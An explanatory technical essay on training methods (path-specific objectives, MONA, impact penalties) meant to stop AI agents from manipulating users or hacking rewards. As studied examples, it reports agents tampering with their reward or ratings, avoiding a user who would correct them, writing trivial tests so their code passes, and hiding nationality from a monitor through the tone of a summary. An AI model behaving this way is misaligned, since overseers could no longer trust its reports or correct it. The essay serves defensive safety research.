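| The system may need separate roles | Another agent may rely on a measure of this agent's performance |

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not remove the agent's incentive to influence it. The recommender's reward counts only clicks, but opinions affect clicks, so recommendations still affect the reward through opinions. Farquhar and colleagues leave the reward as it is and change which of its causes count in training. The resulting agent is safe only if its unintended influence on the delicate state does little harm. They call this condition stability, and a later section examines it.

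### The path-specific objective

From here on, S stands for the ordinary state of the environment and Z for the delicate state. At each step, the agent observes both, takes an action A and receives a reward. S, Z and A can all affect both parts of the next state. To evaluate one action, we assume the agent will follow a given policy π afterwards, usually the one it currently expects to follow, so the problem has only one decision.

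We also choose a default action a′. The excluded arrows are those that lead into the delicate state from the action being evaluated, from later actions and from the ordinary state. By Pearl's definition, they carry the values they would have had under a′, so the delicate state develops exactly as it would have after the default action. The path-specific objective for an action a is the expected value of

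Y(a, Z(a′)) − Y(a′)

where Y is the return. The second term is the same for every action, so the agent can ignore it and maximise the first. This has the same form as the natural direct effect, but Z now stands for a whole sequence of values.

If the agent acts at time 0, the calculation for the next two steps is:

S₁ = S₁(a), Z₁ = Z₁(a′)

A₁ = π(S₁(a), Z₁(a′))

S₂ = f_S(S₁(a), Z₁(a′), A₁, U_S), Z₂ = Z₂(a′)

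Only the ordinary state responds to the action being evaluated. The delicate state takes its default values, which still affect rewards and later actions.

In the recommender example, let the default be the neutral post. The neutral post scores 5. The polarising post scores 5 − 1 + 0 = 4 because its effect on opinions no longer counts. The agent therefore shows the neutral post.

### Why the incentive disappears

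In the modified model, the action does not affect the delicate state Z, either directly or through other variables. No path therefore runs from the action through Z to the return, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on Z. This also follows from the definition of the incentive, because Z has the value Z(a′) whichever action the agent takes, so letting Z respond as if the agent had taken another action does not change the return.

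The real environment still contains the path, but an agent that maximises the path-specific objective there makes the same choices as one that maximises ordinary return in the modified model. Since the agent's incentives depend on what its training optimises, Farquhar and colleagues apply the test to the modified diagram.

This argument requires that the values used for Z(a′) not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. If designers measured users' opinions after showing them the posts and used those measurements as the default, they would restore the path they meant to remove.

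The agent may still change the delicate state as a side effect. Suppose a third post is a fascinating news report that would get 7 clicks if the user's opinions didn't change, but it also polarises the user, which raises the total to 10. Under the path-specific objective, the news report scores 7 and the neutral post scores 5, so the agent shows the news report. Farquhar and colleagues interpret such an agent as not *intending* to influence opinions.

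An impact measure instead penalises the difference between users' actual opinions and those they would have held after a safe post. If the penalty for polarising a user were more than 5 clicks, the agent would avoid the news report. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) describes the distinction as trying to avoid change versus not trying to cause it. Impact measures protect better against side effects, but they can also give the agent a reason to prevent changes in opinion that users would have chosen for themselves.

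### One step is identified, but several are not

When only the next reward matters, experiments can determine the path-specific objective. The only excluded arrow that matters leads directly from the action to Z₁, so there is no recanting witness. If S₁ and Z₁ have no unmeasured common cause with each other or with the reward, the edge g-formula gives

E[Y(a, Z₁(a′))] = Σ_{s,z} E[Y | a, s, z] P(S₁ = s | a) P(Z₁ = z | a′)

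where every term is also conditional on the state in which the agent acts.

With more steps, S₁ becomes a recanting witness. The action affects S₁ along a selected path. From there, S₁ affects later rewards along the selected path through S₂ and along the excluded path through Z₂. The objective therefore uses S₁(a) to calculate the next ordinary state and S₁(a′) to calculate the next delicate state. By the theorem of Avin and colleagues, experiments can't determine such an effect. (Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reverse the theorem's condition when they restate it, but they correctly identify S₁ as the problem.)

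This can affect which action the agent should choose. Suppose a site is considering a new way to rank posts on Monday:

- With the old ranking, 40% of users come back on Tuesday. With the new one, 60% do, and there are also 0.2 more clicks per user on Monday.
- Users who come back on Tuesday see posts that make them interested in football, and they are still using the site on Wednesday. Nobody else becomes interested.
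- On Wednesday, each user who is still using the site and is interested in football clicks once.

The ordinary return is 0.4 clicks per user for the old ranking and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for the new one. Let interest in football be the delicate state and the old ranking the default. When we evaluate the new ranking, a user clicks on Wednesday only if they would have come back under *both* rankings. Anywhere from 0% to 40% of users could be in this group, so the new ranking scores between 0.2 and 0.6. The old one scores 0.4, and no experiment can determine which ranking scores higher under this objective.

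Designers can find the answer with a simulator, because it can run the same users under both rankings. Without one, they might draw each user's interest at random from its distribution under the old ranking. The new ranking would then score 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44, and the old one 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The difference is 0.28, but the original objective allows a difference of at most 0.2.

Such an approximation still removes the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues note that this is true of all their ways of estimating Z(a′), because none of them has a path from the action to the values used for Z. A poor estimate can make the agent choose the wrong action, but not because that action changes the delicate state. The training method MONA, covered in the next section, avoids the problem of later steps by removing them from the training signal.

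### Setting the default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default values of the delicate state:

| Default | Value used for the delicate state | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | The value it would have reached if the agent had followed a trusted policy | A good enough simulation of the whole system |
| Baseline rule | A prediction from a rule about how it changes | Knowledge of how it usually develops |
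| Frozen state | Its value when the agent makes the decision | A record of its value, and reason to expect little change |

They consider the baseline policy the most principled option and the other two options heuristics. If designers instead use the values that result from the agent's own actions, the objective is just the ordinary one.

Suppose a recommender is planning for the month before a football World Cup, when many people become interested in football anyway. If it treats preferences as frozen, it would undervalue football posts later in the month. A baseline rule could include the usual rise in interest before a tournament. A baseline policy could also account for interest caused by the posts the trusted policy would show.

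The trusted policy must be a reasonable choice. If designers use an existing recommender that polarises people, the objective values every post as if the users were already polarised. Polarised users may click mainly on polarising posts, in which case the new agent would show those posts too, even with no incentive to polarise anyone. The reference value again matters because of an interaction, here between the post and the user's polarisation.

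The default policy should also stay fixed while the agent learns. Otherwise, the objective changes during training, and the standard proofs that learning algorithms converge may not apply. All three methods require some measurement of the delicate state, which is hard to get when that state consists of people's beliefs. The agent does not need to observe everything, because designers can still calculate the objective during training if they can measure the rest.

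### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, but the agent can barge them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
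| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. To calculate the path-specific objective, we hold the person's position fixed at its current value whenever the agent makes a decision. At the start, the person is on the path, so the short path has a return of 0 under this objective, and the agent takes the long path for a return of 1.

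Barging and then taking the long path also scores 1, because the payoffs include no penalty for delay. The objective removes the incentive to barge without discouraging it. Even a small penalty for delay would make going straight to the long path the better choice.

They also test an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. If it accidentally pushes the person into the river, it takes the short path on its next decision, because the frozen position is now "river". To compare the agents, Farquhar and colleagues calculate a corrected return, which subtracts 11 for barging:

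| Agent | Behaviour | Return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short path if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The standard agent's corrected return is 10 − 11 = −1. The path-specific agent without random actions never barges, so its return stays at 1. With random actions, the agent pushes the person into the river in about 5% of episodes. Its return is therefore about 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, close to the reported 1.43, and subtracting 0.05 × 11 gives a corrected return of 0.9. If the agent still took the long path after an accident, its corrected return would be about 0.45.

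In this simple case, designers could train the agent on the corrected return. Farquhar and colleagues use the corrected return only to check the result, because nobody would know what penalty to set for a truly delicate state. Ordinary return is misleading here because the random actions raise it from 1 to 1.43 by causing accidents. Designers who adjusted the amount of randomness to maximise it would end up with more people in the river.

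### Earlier designs as special cases

Several earlier proposals for safer agents also replace part of the environment with a default version of it. Farquhar and colleagues classify them as follows:

| Design | Delicate state | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | Users' preferences | Frozen state |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | Frozen state |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function | Baseline policy |
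| Decoupled approval | The process that generates rewards | The agent's own policy, sampled separately |

Everitt and colleagues suggest training a recommender on *predicted* clicks. The predictions come from a frozen preference model, trained separately to represent users' original preferences, so changing a user's opinions does not change the reward. The model must predict what the user would click on if the posts they have seen since had not affected them. One way to do this is to train it on users' responses to posts offered individually.

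The next two designs deal with agents that can influence their own reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two tiles store the reward for each diamond and each rock, and standing on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The user wants diamonds but not rocks. The initial settings reward rocks instead, and visiting the user corrects them. The designs lead to different behaviour:

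| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, planning for later changes to it | Leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes to it | Neither changes the tiles nor avoids the user |
| Counterfactual reward function | Collects diamonds |

Current-reward-function optimisation means that the agent evaluates all future states with the reward function it has now. Setting a tile to +1 therefore doesn't make a future rock worth any more. But the reward function also determines what the agent will do later. An agent that plans for this has an incentive to avoid the user, because after a correction it would start working against its current reward function. The incentive comes from the path

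action → reward function → later action → later state → reward

An agent can avoid this incentive by planning as if its current reward function will also determine all its later actions. The agent then uses the frozen reward function both to calculate rewards and to predict its own behaviour, as the path-specific objective requires. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to the reward function, while some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent actually takes, may account for them.

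An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function may make it harder to meet the user's later requests. If it currently gets rewards for rocks, it might push a diamond into a corner where nobody can get it out, and the user might then ask for diamonds. The result also depends on the assumption that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the environment. For example, if other agents can inspect the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues covers this case too, because it uses the delicate state's default value wherever that state has an effect.

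With a counterfactual reward function, the agent maximises the reward function that it *would* have if it had followed a safe policy. Suppose the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then set the reward to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, so it collects diamonds whatever the tiles currently show. The agent still observes its actual reward function and can use it to infer the counterfactual one, so it has an incentive to make the actual one more informative. This is often useful because it leads the agent to find out what the user wants, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it could also lead an agent to interrogate the user forcefully.

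Decoupled approval, proposed by Uesato and colleagues in 2020, has the agent take one action and receive feedback on another, drawn separately from the same policy. Suppose an agent can either work, which an overseer rates 1, or tamper with the feedback, which the overseer rates 0. Tampering changes the recorded rating to 10, whatever rating the overseer gave. In ordinary training, work earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With decoupled approval, if the policy tampers half the time, work gets an average rating of (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, while tampering gets (0 + 10)/2 = 5.

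Work now has the higher rating, because tampering raises the ratings of both actions equally. But the default comes from the policy being trained, so work's advantage depends on how often that policy tampers. If it tampers 90% of the time, the advantage falls to 0.1, and if it always tampers, the advantage disappears because both actions get a rating of 10.

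## Removing later consequences from the training signal

To use a path-specific objective, designers have to name the delicate state and estimate how it would have developed without the agent's influence. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", that requires neither. An action gets no credit for rewards at later steps. Instead, an overseer, which can be a person or another model, judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task.

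MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps that are not enough separately, such as blocking a camera and then doing something the camera would have prevented. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering a user to get a good rating.

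### Two objectives for a three-step task

Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rewards at the three steps. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much each action improves the prospects for later steps. Training chooses each action to maximise the expected value of:

| Action | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| First | r₁ + r₂ + r₃ | r₁ + v₁ |
| Second | r₂ + r₃ | r₂ + v₂ |
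| Third | r₃ | r₃ + v₃ |

The table leaves out the lower weight that ordinary training often gives to later rewards. To implement MONA, programmers can cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard learning algorithm on the pieces.

For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. With three steps left, the agent can push a box in immediately, or it can block the camera and then push in two boxes:

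| First action | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Push a box in | 0.99 | 0.99 + 0 = 0.99 |
| Block the camera | −0.01 + 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.97 | −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98 |

Here the overseer gives blocking the camera an approval of 0.99 because they expect the agent to push in one box afterwards. They haven't noticed the hack and see blocking the camera only as a wasted step, but that is enough to make pushing a box in the better choice. The margin is only 0.01, so if the overseer overrated blocking the camera by more than that, the agent would learn to block it.

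### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA with the graphical test for control incentives, which checks for a path from an action through a variable to a reward used to train that action. In ordinary training, the first action affects every later state and is trained on all the later rewards. The agent can therefore have an incentive to influence any of those states.

Under MONA, only the immediate reward r₁ and the approval v₁ count towards the first action. According to Theorem 3.1 in the paper, the agent may have an incentive to control r₁, v₁ and the state its action directly produces, depending on the task, but it has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

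The agent can still gain by making an action look more useful than it is. But it has no incentive to win the overseer's trust today in order to get better ratings tomorrow, unless doing so also improves today's rating.

The theorem requires that approval not depend on what actually happens later. If the overseer waited to see the results of the first action before rating it, a path would again run from that action through later states to v₁.

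Developers who train chatbots on human preferences usually have people rate single replies. David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, says in an interview with Filan (2025) that this is already a kind of MONA. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows that such training can still lead to hacking. When a reward model scored single replies, the chatbot learned habits that raised its score, such as beginning with "Okay" and asking several questions at once. Training on whole conversations, with the average score as the reward, produced some of the same habits. The experiment did not test MONA, but each of these hacks takes only one step, so MONA would not remove the incentive for them.

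### Writing tests for one's own code

Farquhar and colleagues first tested MONA on two-step tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards, with the first step's reward also serving as approval. The only difference was that ordinary training counted the second step's reward towards the first action, while MONA did not.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not asked whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could hack this reward by writing tests so simple that trivial code would pass them. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a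 "bad programmer", which left room for improvement.

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher rewards, but MONA's code did better on tests that neither method had used in training. One problem asked for code to sort a list. The ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list.

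Filan objects that trivial tests can be perfectly correct, so a reward for correctness gives a MONA agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner replies that the rating model probably also gave higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, as a human would, and that the team did not try rewarding correctness alone. Both methods used the same rating model, so its rating criteria alone can't explain why the results differed. But they may explain why MONA's tests were good, since removing the incentive to write bad tests does not create one to write good tests.

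The coding agents also sometimes used a single-step hack, writing code that listed the expected answer to each test. MONA does not prevent this, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it.

### Hiding nationality in a summary

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It earned 1 if its decision matched the one in the data and −1 if it didn't. The researchers generated the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it, with Welsh applicants accepted and English applicants rejected. A model that ignored nationality could therefore earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

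A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary, in an attempt to block the path

nationality → summary → decision

The hack was to pass on the applicant's nationality without the monitor noticing. Over five runs, the MONA agent received a reward of about 0.4, and the ordinarily trained agent received more. The monitor almost never penalised either agent. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed, so only the ordinary agent was using nationality.

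It did this through the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh applicant's income was slightly above her expenses, the summary was favorable and cited her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the summary was cautionary and cited "very little disposable income".

The monitor does not seem to have caused this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

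Filan points out that MONA still rewards the second step for using any trace of nationality that gets into the summary by accident. Lindner accepts that stronger training might teach a model to use such traces. He expects this to be less likely when the hidden information is more complex than a choice between two nationalities.

### Blocking a camera

The third task is a larger version of the camera example, with two boxes on a 4×4 grid and up to 50 steps. Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on a calculation of how well a policy that pushes in only one box would do from each position, which required knowing the intended behaviour in advance.

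Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural networks trained on this task:

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA succeeds only because approval leads the agent to other actions before it discovers the hack. They started with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA replaced this with the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch, so it can also remove a hack that an agent has already learned.

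They also varied how many later steps counted towards each action, using an exact planning method instead of a neural network. Counting more steps made the agent more likely to complete the task, but also more likely to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made the agent less reliable, but even with large errors, it did well without hacking at some number of steps.

Without approval, the agent had to count rewards over more steps to complete the task, because most single moves earn only the −0.01 penalty. But it blocked the camera less often than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

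A further experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried ways of cooperating, including using their opening bids as coded signals, but eventually bid up to their limits under both ordinary training and MONA.

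### Where the approval comes from

The overseer in the camera task knew the right answer, but a real overseer has to predict which actions will be useful. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to do this, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | How a hack could return |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task themselves | The overseer would have to include the hack in their own plan |
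| The overseer judges how useful the action is | The overseer could wrongly believe that the first step of a hack is useful |
| A prediction market or research team makes a forecast | The forecasters could foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent could lead the overseer to complete the hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent could learn any hack that works in the simulator |
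| The overseer uses the actual results | The method becomes ordinary training |

The safer options also restrict the agent more. With the first option, for instance, the agent can learn only actions that would help the overseer carry out a plan of their own.

The researchers tested a version of the fourth option on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the hack returned. The reward from the agent's second step did not count towards the first, but the summary could now affect approval through the frozen copy's decision.

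Filan describes a more general problem, in which an overseer foresees the reward from a hack but not how the agent will get it. Such an overseer might approve of a business plan because it will be profitable, without realising that the profits depend on something dishonest. An overseer who foresees neither the hack nor its reward has no reason to approve of the first step, and one who understands the hack will disapprove. Lindner agrees that the problem could arise, for example with a prediction market, but thinks it unlikely when a person imagines the consequences for themselves.

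Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera task with predictions from two simple models, one for the probability of the intended behaviour and one for the probability of hacking. Approval was the first probability minus the second. The best version never blocked the camera, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Training was also short, at no more than 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run.

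Heath's second model also learned to recognise this hack, whereas MONA is intended for hacks that the overseer can't recognise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe.

### What the agent can no longer learn

MONA also removes the incentive for useful long-term plans, unless the overseer can see their value. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Filan thinks this example is less of a problem for MONA, because experts took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program with approval from a good amateur player to measure how much MONA weakens its play.

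A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer, because it is often easier to recognise a good action than to think of one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the return an expert would get by taking over after the action, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. If approval instead equals the highest possible return, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the measured reward. When that reward is flawed, the policy can include the hacks that MONA was meant to prevent.

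In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah respond to a question about whether the overseer could simply choose the actions itself. They say that the agents' true performance rose during training, which suggests that the agents learned to do better than the overseer would. But they did not test an overseer acting alone, and in the coding task they had told the agent to perform badly at the start.

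Another reader asked for tests on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to hack. The team had tried more realistic tasks but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work, so their experiments don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on such tasks. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA on existing systems, where they thought serious reward hacking was still rare.

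We can compare MONA with a path-specific objective using the earlier recommender. The path-specific objective ignores the 3 clicks that the polarising post gains by changing the user's opinions, so its 4 direct clicks lose to the neutral post's 5. With MONA, the result depends on when the clicks happen:

- If all the clicks happen in the same step, the polarising post gets 7 and the neutral post gets 5. The agent shows the polarising post unless the overseer's approval of the neutral post is more than 2 points higher.
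- If the 3 extra clicks happen in a later step, they don't count. The polarising post gets 4, and the agent shows the neutral post unless the overseer's approval favours the polarising one by more than 1 point.

MONA does not require designers to know that opinions need protecting, or what users' opinions would otherwise have been. But if a post is so informative that users return the next day, regardless of any change in their opinions, a path-specific objective that covers both days credits the post for the extra visits, while MONA does so only if the overseer predicts them.

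The length of a step therefore matters. Lindner suggests making each step as long as possible while keeping it too short for the agent to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not recover from. Planning further ahead usually increases the reward an agent can earn, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues describe a task in which an agent that considers only the next reward earns the maximum total of 91, while one that considers the next two earns −91.

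## Influence that remains after a pathway is cut

Path-specific objectives and MONA both change what an agent gets credit for in training. Designers usually want something more direct, such as a recommender that leaves users' political opinions alone. There are three separate claims to check:

- The training objective gives the agent no incentive to influence the protected state.
- The trained policy does not seek to influence that state.
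- The policy does not influence that state.

The graphical test for control incentives can establish only the first claim. Training can produce a policy that pursues something other than the training objective, and a policy that doesn't aim to change opinions can still change them.

### Side effects and omitted states

Suppose a recommender can show a neutral post (a = 0), which is the default, or a political one (a = 1). Let Z stand for the user's opinions and W for the user's anger. The political post changes both, so Z = W = a. Suppose first that anger has no effect on clicks:

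Clicks = 2 + 3Z + a

The political post gets 6 clicks and the neutral post gets 2. If the designers protect opinions, the path-specific objective holds Z at 0, and the political post scores 3 while the neutral post scores 2. The agent therefore shows the political post, as it did the polarising news report in the earlier example, and the user's opinions change just as much as they would under ordinary training.

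*The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention in a way that separates such side effects from goals. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be equally willing to take another action that was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if something else were certain to destroy it. By this test, the path-specific agent doesn't intend to change opinions. Its score ignores the user's actual opinions, so the neutral post would still score 2 even if those opinions were guaranteed to change after it too.

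A path-specific objective can remove the control incentive on opinions but leave the impact incentive, a broader concept that researchers defined later. The impact incentive also covers variables that an optimal agent would predictably change as a side effect, so the agent may still change people's opinions without an incentive to control them.

Now suppose that anger also produces clicks, and that the political post is less appealing in itself:

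Clicks = 2 + 3Z + 4W − a

If the designers still protect only opinions, the political post scores 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 and the neutral post scores 2. The agent has an incentive to make the user angry, so it shows the political post, which also changes the user's opinions even though they are protected. If the designers had also held anger fixed, the political post would have scored 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent would have shown the neutral one.

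### A simulated recommender

In their paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues measured how much influence remained in a simulation designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a recommender receives a sample of users and picks a type of article for each. A click earns a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more likely to appear in later samples. Users also become more interested in the types of article they see.

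The recommenders are small neural networks that learn to predict clicks. Every 10 steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst ones. Left unchanged, this process gradually favours predictable users and makes their tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with attracting users through good service. They then changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it was calculated as if users' preferences had default values. The three defaults were a frozen state (users' starting preferences), a baseline policy (recommending articles at random) and a baseline rule (each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular with that user at every step).

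Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, preferences drifted more slowly with all three versions than with ordinary training. The version based on random articles did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that picked articles at random and learned nothing caused some drift, because users in this simulation grow to like what they see. Accurate recommenders cause faster drift, since they keep showing people the same topics.

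An earlier method, context swapping, moves the recommenders to a different environment at every step so that they benefit less from the changes they cause. It seemed to protect preferences at first because it slowed learning. Later it improved accuracy, which led to more drift. A short test could therefore make a method look safe when the recommender is just not very accurate yet.

### Why stability is hard to establish

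Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes people type out a phrase before deleting their files prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives are most useful for states that are stable but vulnerable to deliberate action.

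One example of ordinary behaviour that causes harm is enough to show that a state is unstable. Showing that a state is stable is much harder, because some actions can harm any delicate state and an agent might take them for unrelated reasons. Designers can therefore show only that the agent is unlikely to take harmful actions. This likelihood depends on the agent, the users and the available posts, all of which can change, so a test in a quiet month would be weak evidence about the weeks before an election.

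Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code of a reward function, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The second suggestion is less convincing, because a recommender can change which political views people hear. Farquhar and colleagues also describe how the assumption could fail. The content that a user finds most interesting, given their current views, might also radicalise them. An agent with no incentive to radicalise anyone would then show that content only because the user finds it interesting, as in the first click example.

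### When another variable carries the same information

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that cutting a path can fail even more completely when the protected state is statistically related to other causes of the reward. They criticize the recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks, where the predictions assume users still have their original opinions.

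They illustrate the problem with a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and tries to get the new players to spend money. New players who lose to a stronger opponent tend to credit the opponent's weapon and buy one like it. The game sells a longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace that is no better. To prevent manipulation, the designers hold each player's ranking of the weapons at its original value, which rates the two equally. They expect the agent to predict that players will buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent they meet.

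But players who lose to a mace also learn how to use one. In the data, everyone who has faced the mace both overrates it and knows how to use it, so two explanations of their purchases fit equally well:

- Players buy the mace because they overrate it. Holding the ranking fixed removes this effect, and the agent gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the mace.
- Players buy the mace because they know how to use it. Holding the ranking fixed makes no difference, and the agent keeps choosing that opponent.

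This is a failure of positivity, since the objective depends on players who have learned to use the mace but don't overrate it, and that combination never occurs. The click example has the same problem. Because Z = W = a, the data show only that the neutral post gets 2 clicks and the political one gets 8. With Z held at 0, a model that assigns all 6 extra clicks to opinions would score both posts at 2, while one that assigns them to anger would score the political post at 8. The true equation gives the political post 5.

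If the missing combination occasionally occurs, the agent has to rely on the few people who have it. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then treat every player as if they were the artist.

Carey and colleagues had already warned that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers it criticised agreed that an agent can influence a variable without an incentive to do so, which is why they had added the word "instrumental" to "control incentive". The reply was that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the protected variable.

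Another commenter described a case where the method does work. A site suggests five posts in turn, and users leave as soon as they decline one. They follow links to cat posts 50% of the time and links to panda posts 40% of the time, but anyone who reads one panda post will follow every later panda link. Five panda posts average 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, while five cat posts average about 0.97. With opinions held fixed, the panda posts would average only about 0.66, so the agent shows cats.

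The same commenter pointed out that the method can't prevent influence if every available post changes opinions. Designers could also protect each variable that might act as a proxy, such as knowledge of the mace. But protecting each one removes another way for the agent to earn its reward, until it can no longer do its job well.

### Penalising the change itself

Designers can instead use an impact measure, which penalises a recommender for changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent a user's current preferences as a list of numbers, u, and a post as a list of the same length, x. The post's value to the user is x · u, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

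They compare these preferences with ones that they consider safe, u_safe. The penalty for a post that the user chooses is

x · u − x · u_safe

The training objective adds three scores with equal weight: the value of the chosen posts by the user's actual preferences, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed after seeing random posts. The last two sets of preferences are the safe ones.

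This penalty counts a change only if it affects how much the user values the chosen posts. If a recommender made someone love football but they then chose only posts about cooking, the penalty could be zero.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose choices become more predictable if their preferences move in certain directions. They compared recommenders that maximise the immediate score (myopic) with ones that maximise the total over a series of posts (long-term):

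| Recommender | Value by actual preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random posts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender led users to choose posts that had about zero value under their initial preferences. The penalty prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The high sums in the last two rows are less surprising, because those recommenders were designed to maximise the sum.

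The myopic recommender without a penalty shifted preferences in the same direction as the long-term recommender, though less strongly. It received no reward for later engagement, so removing later rewards from training, as MONA does, would not be enough to prevent such shifts.

The penalty depends on what counts as safe. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see all the available content and choose freely, but they use random posts as an approximation. Random posts can also influence people, as they did in the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues. The penalty also discourages harmless changes that the designers didn't list as safe.

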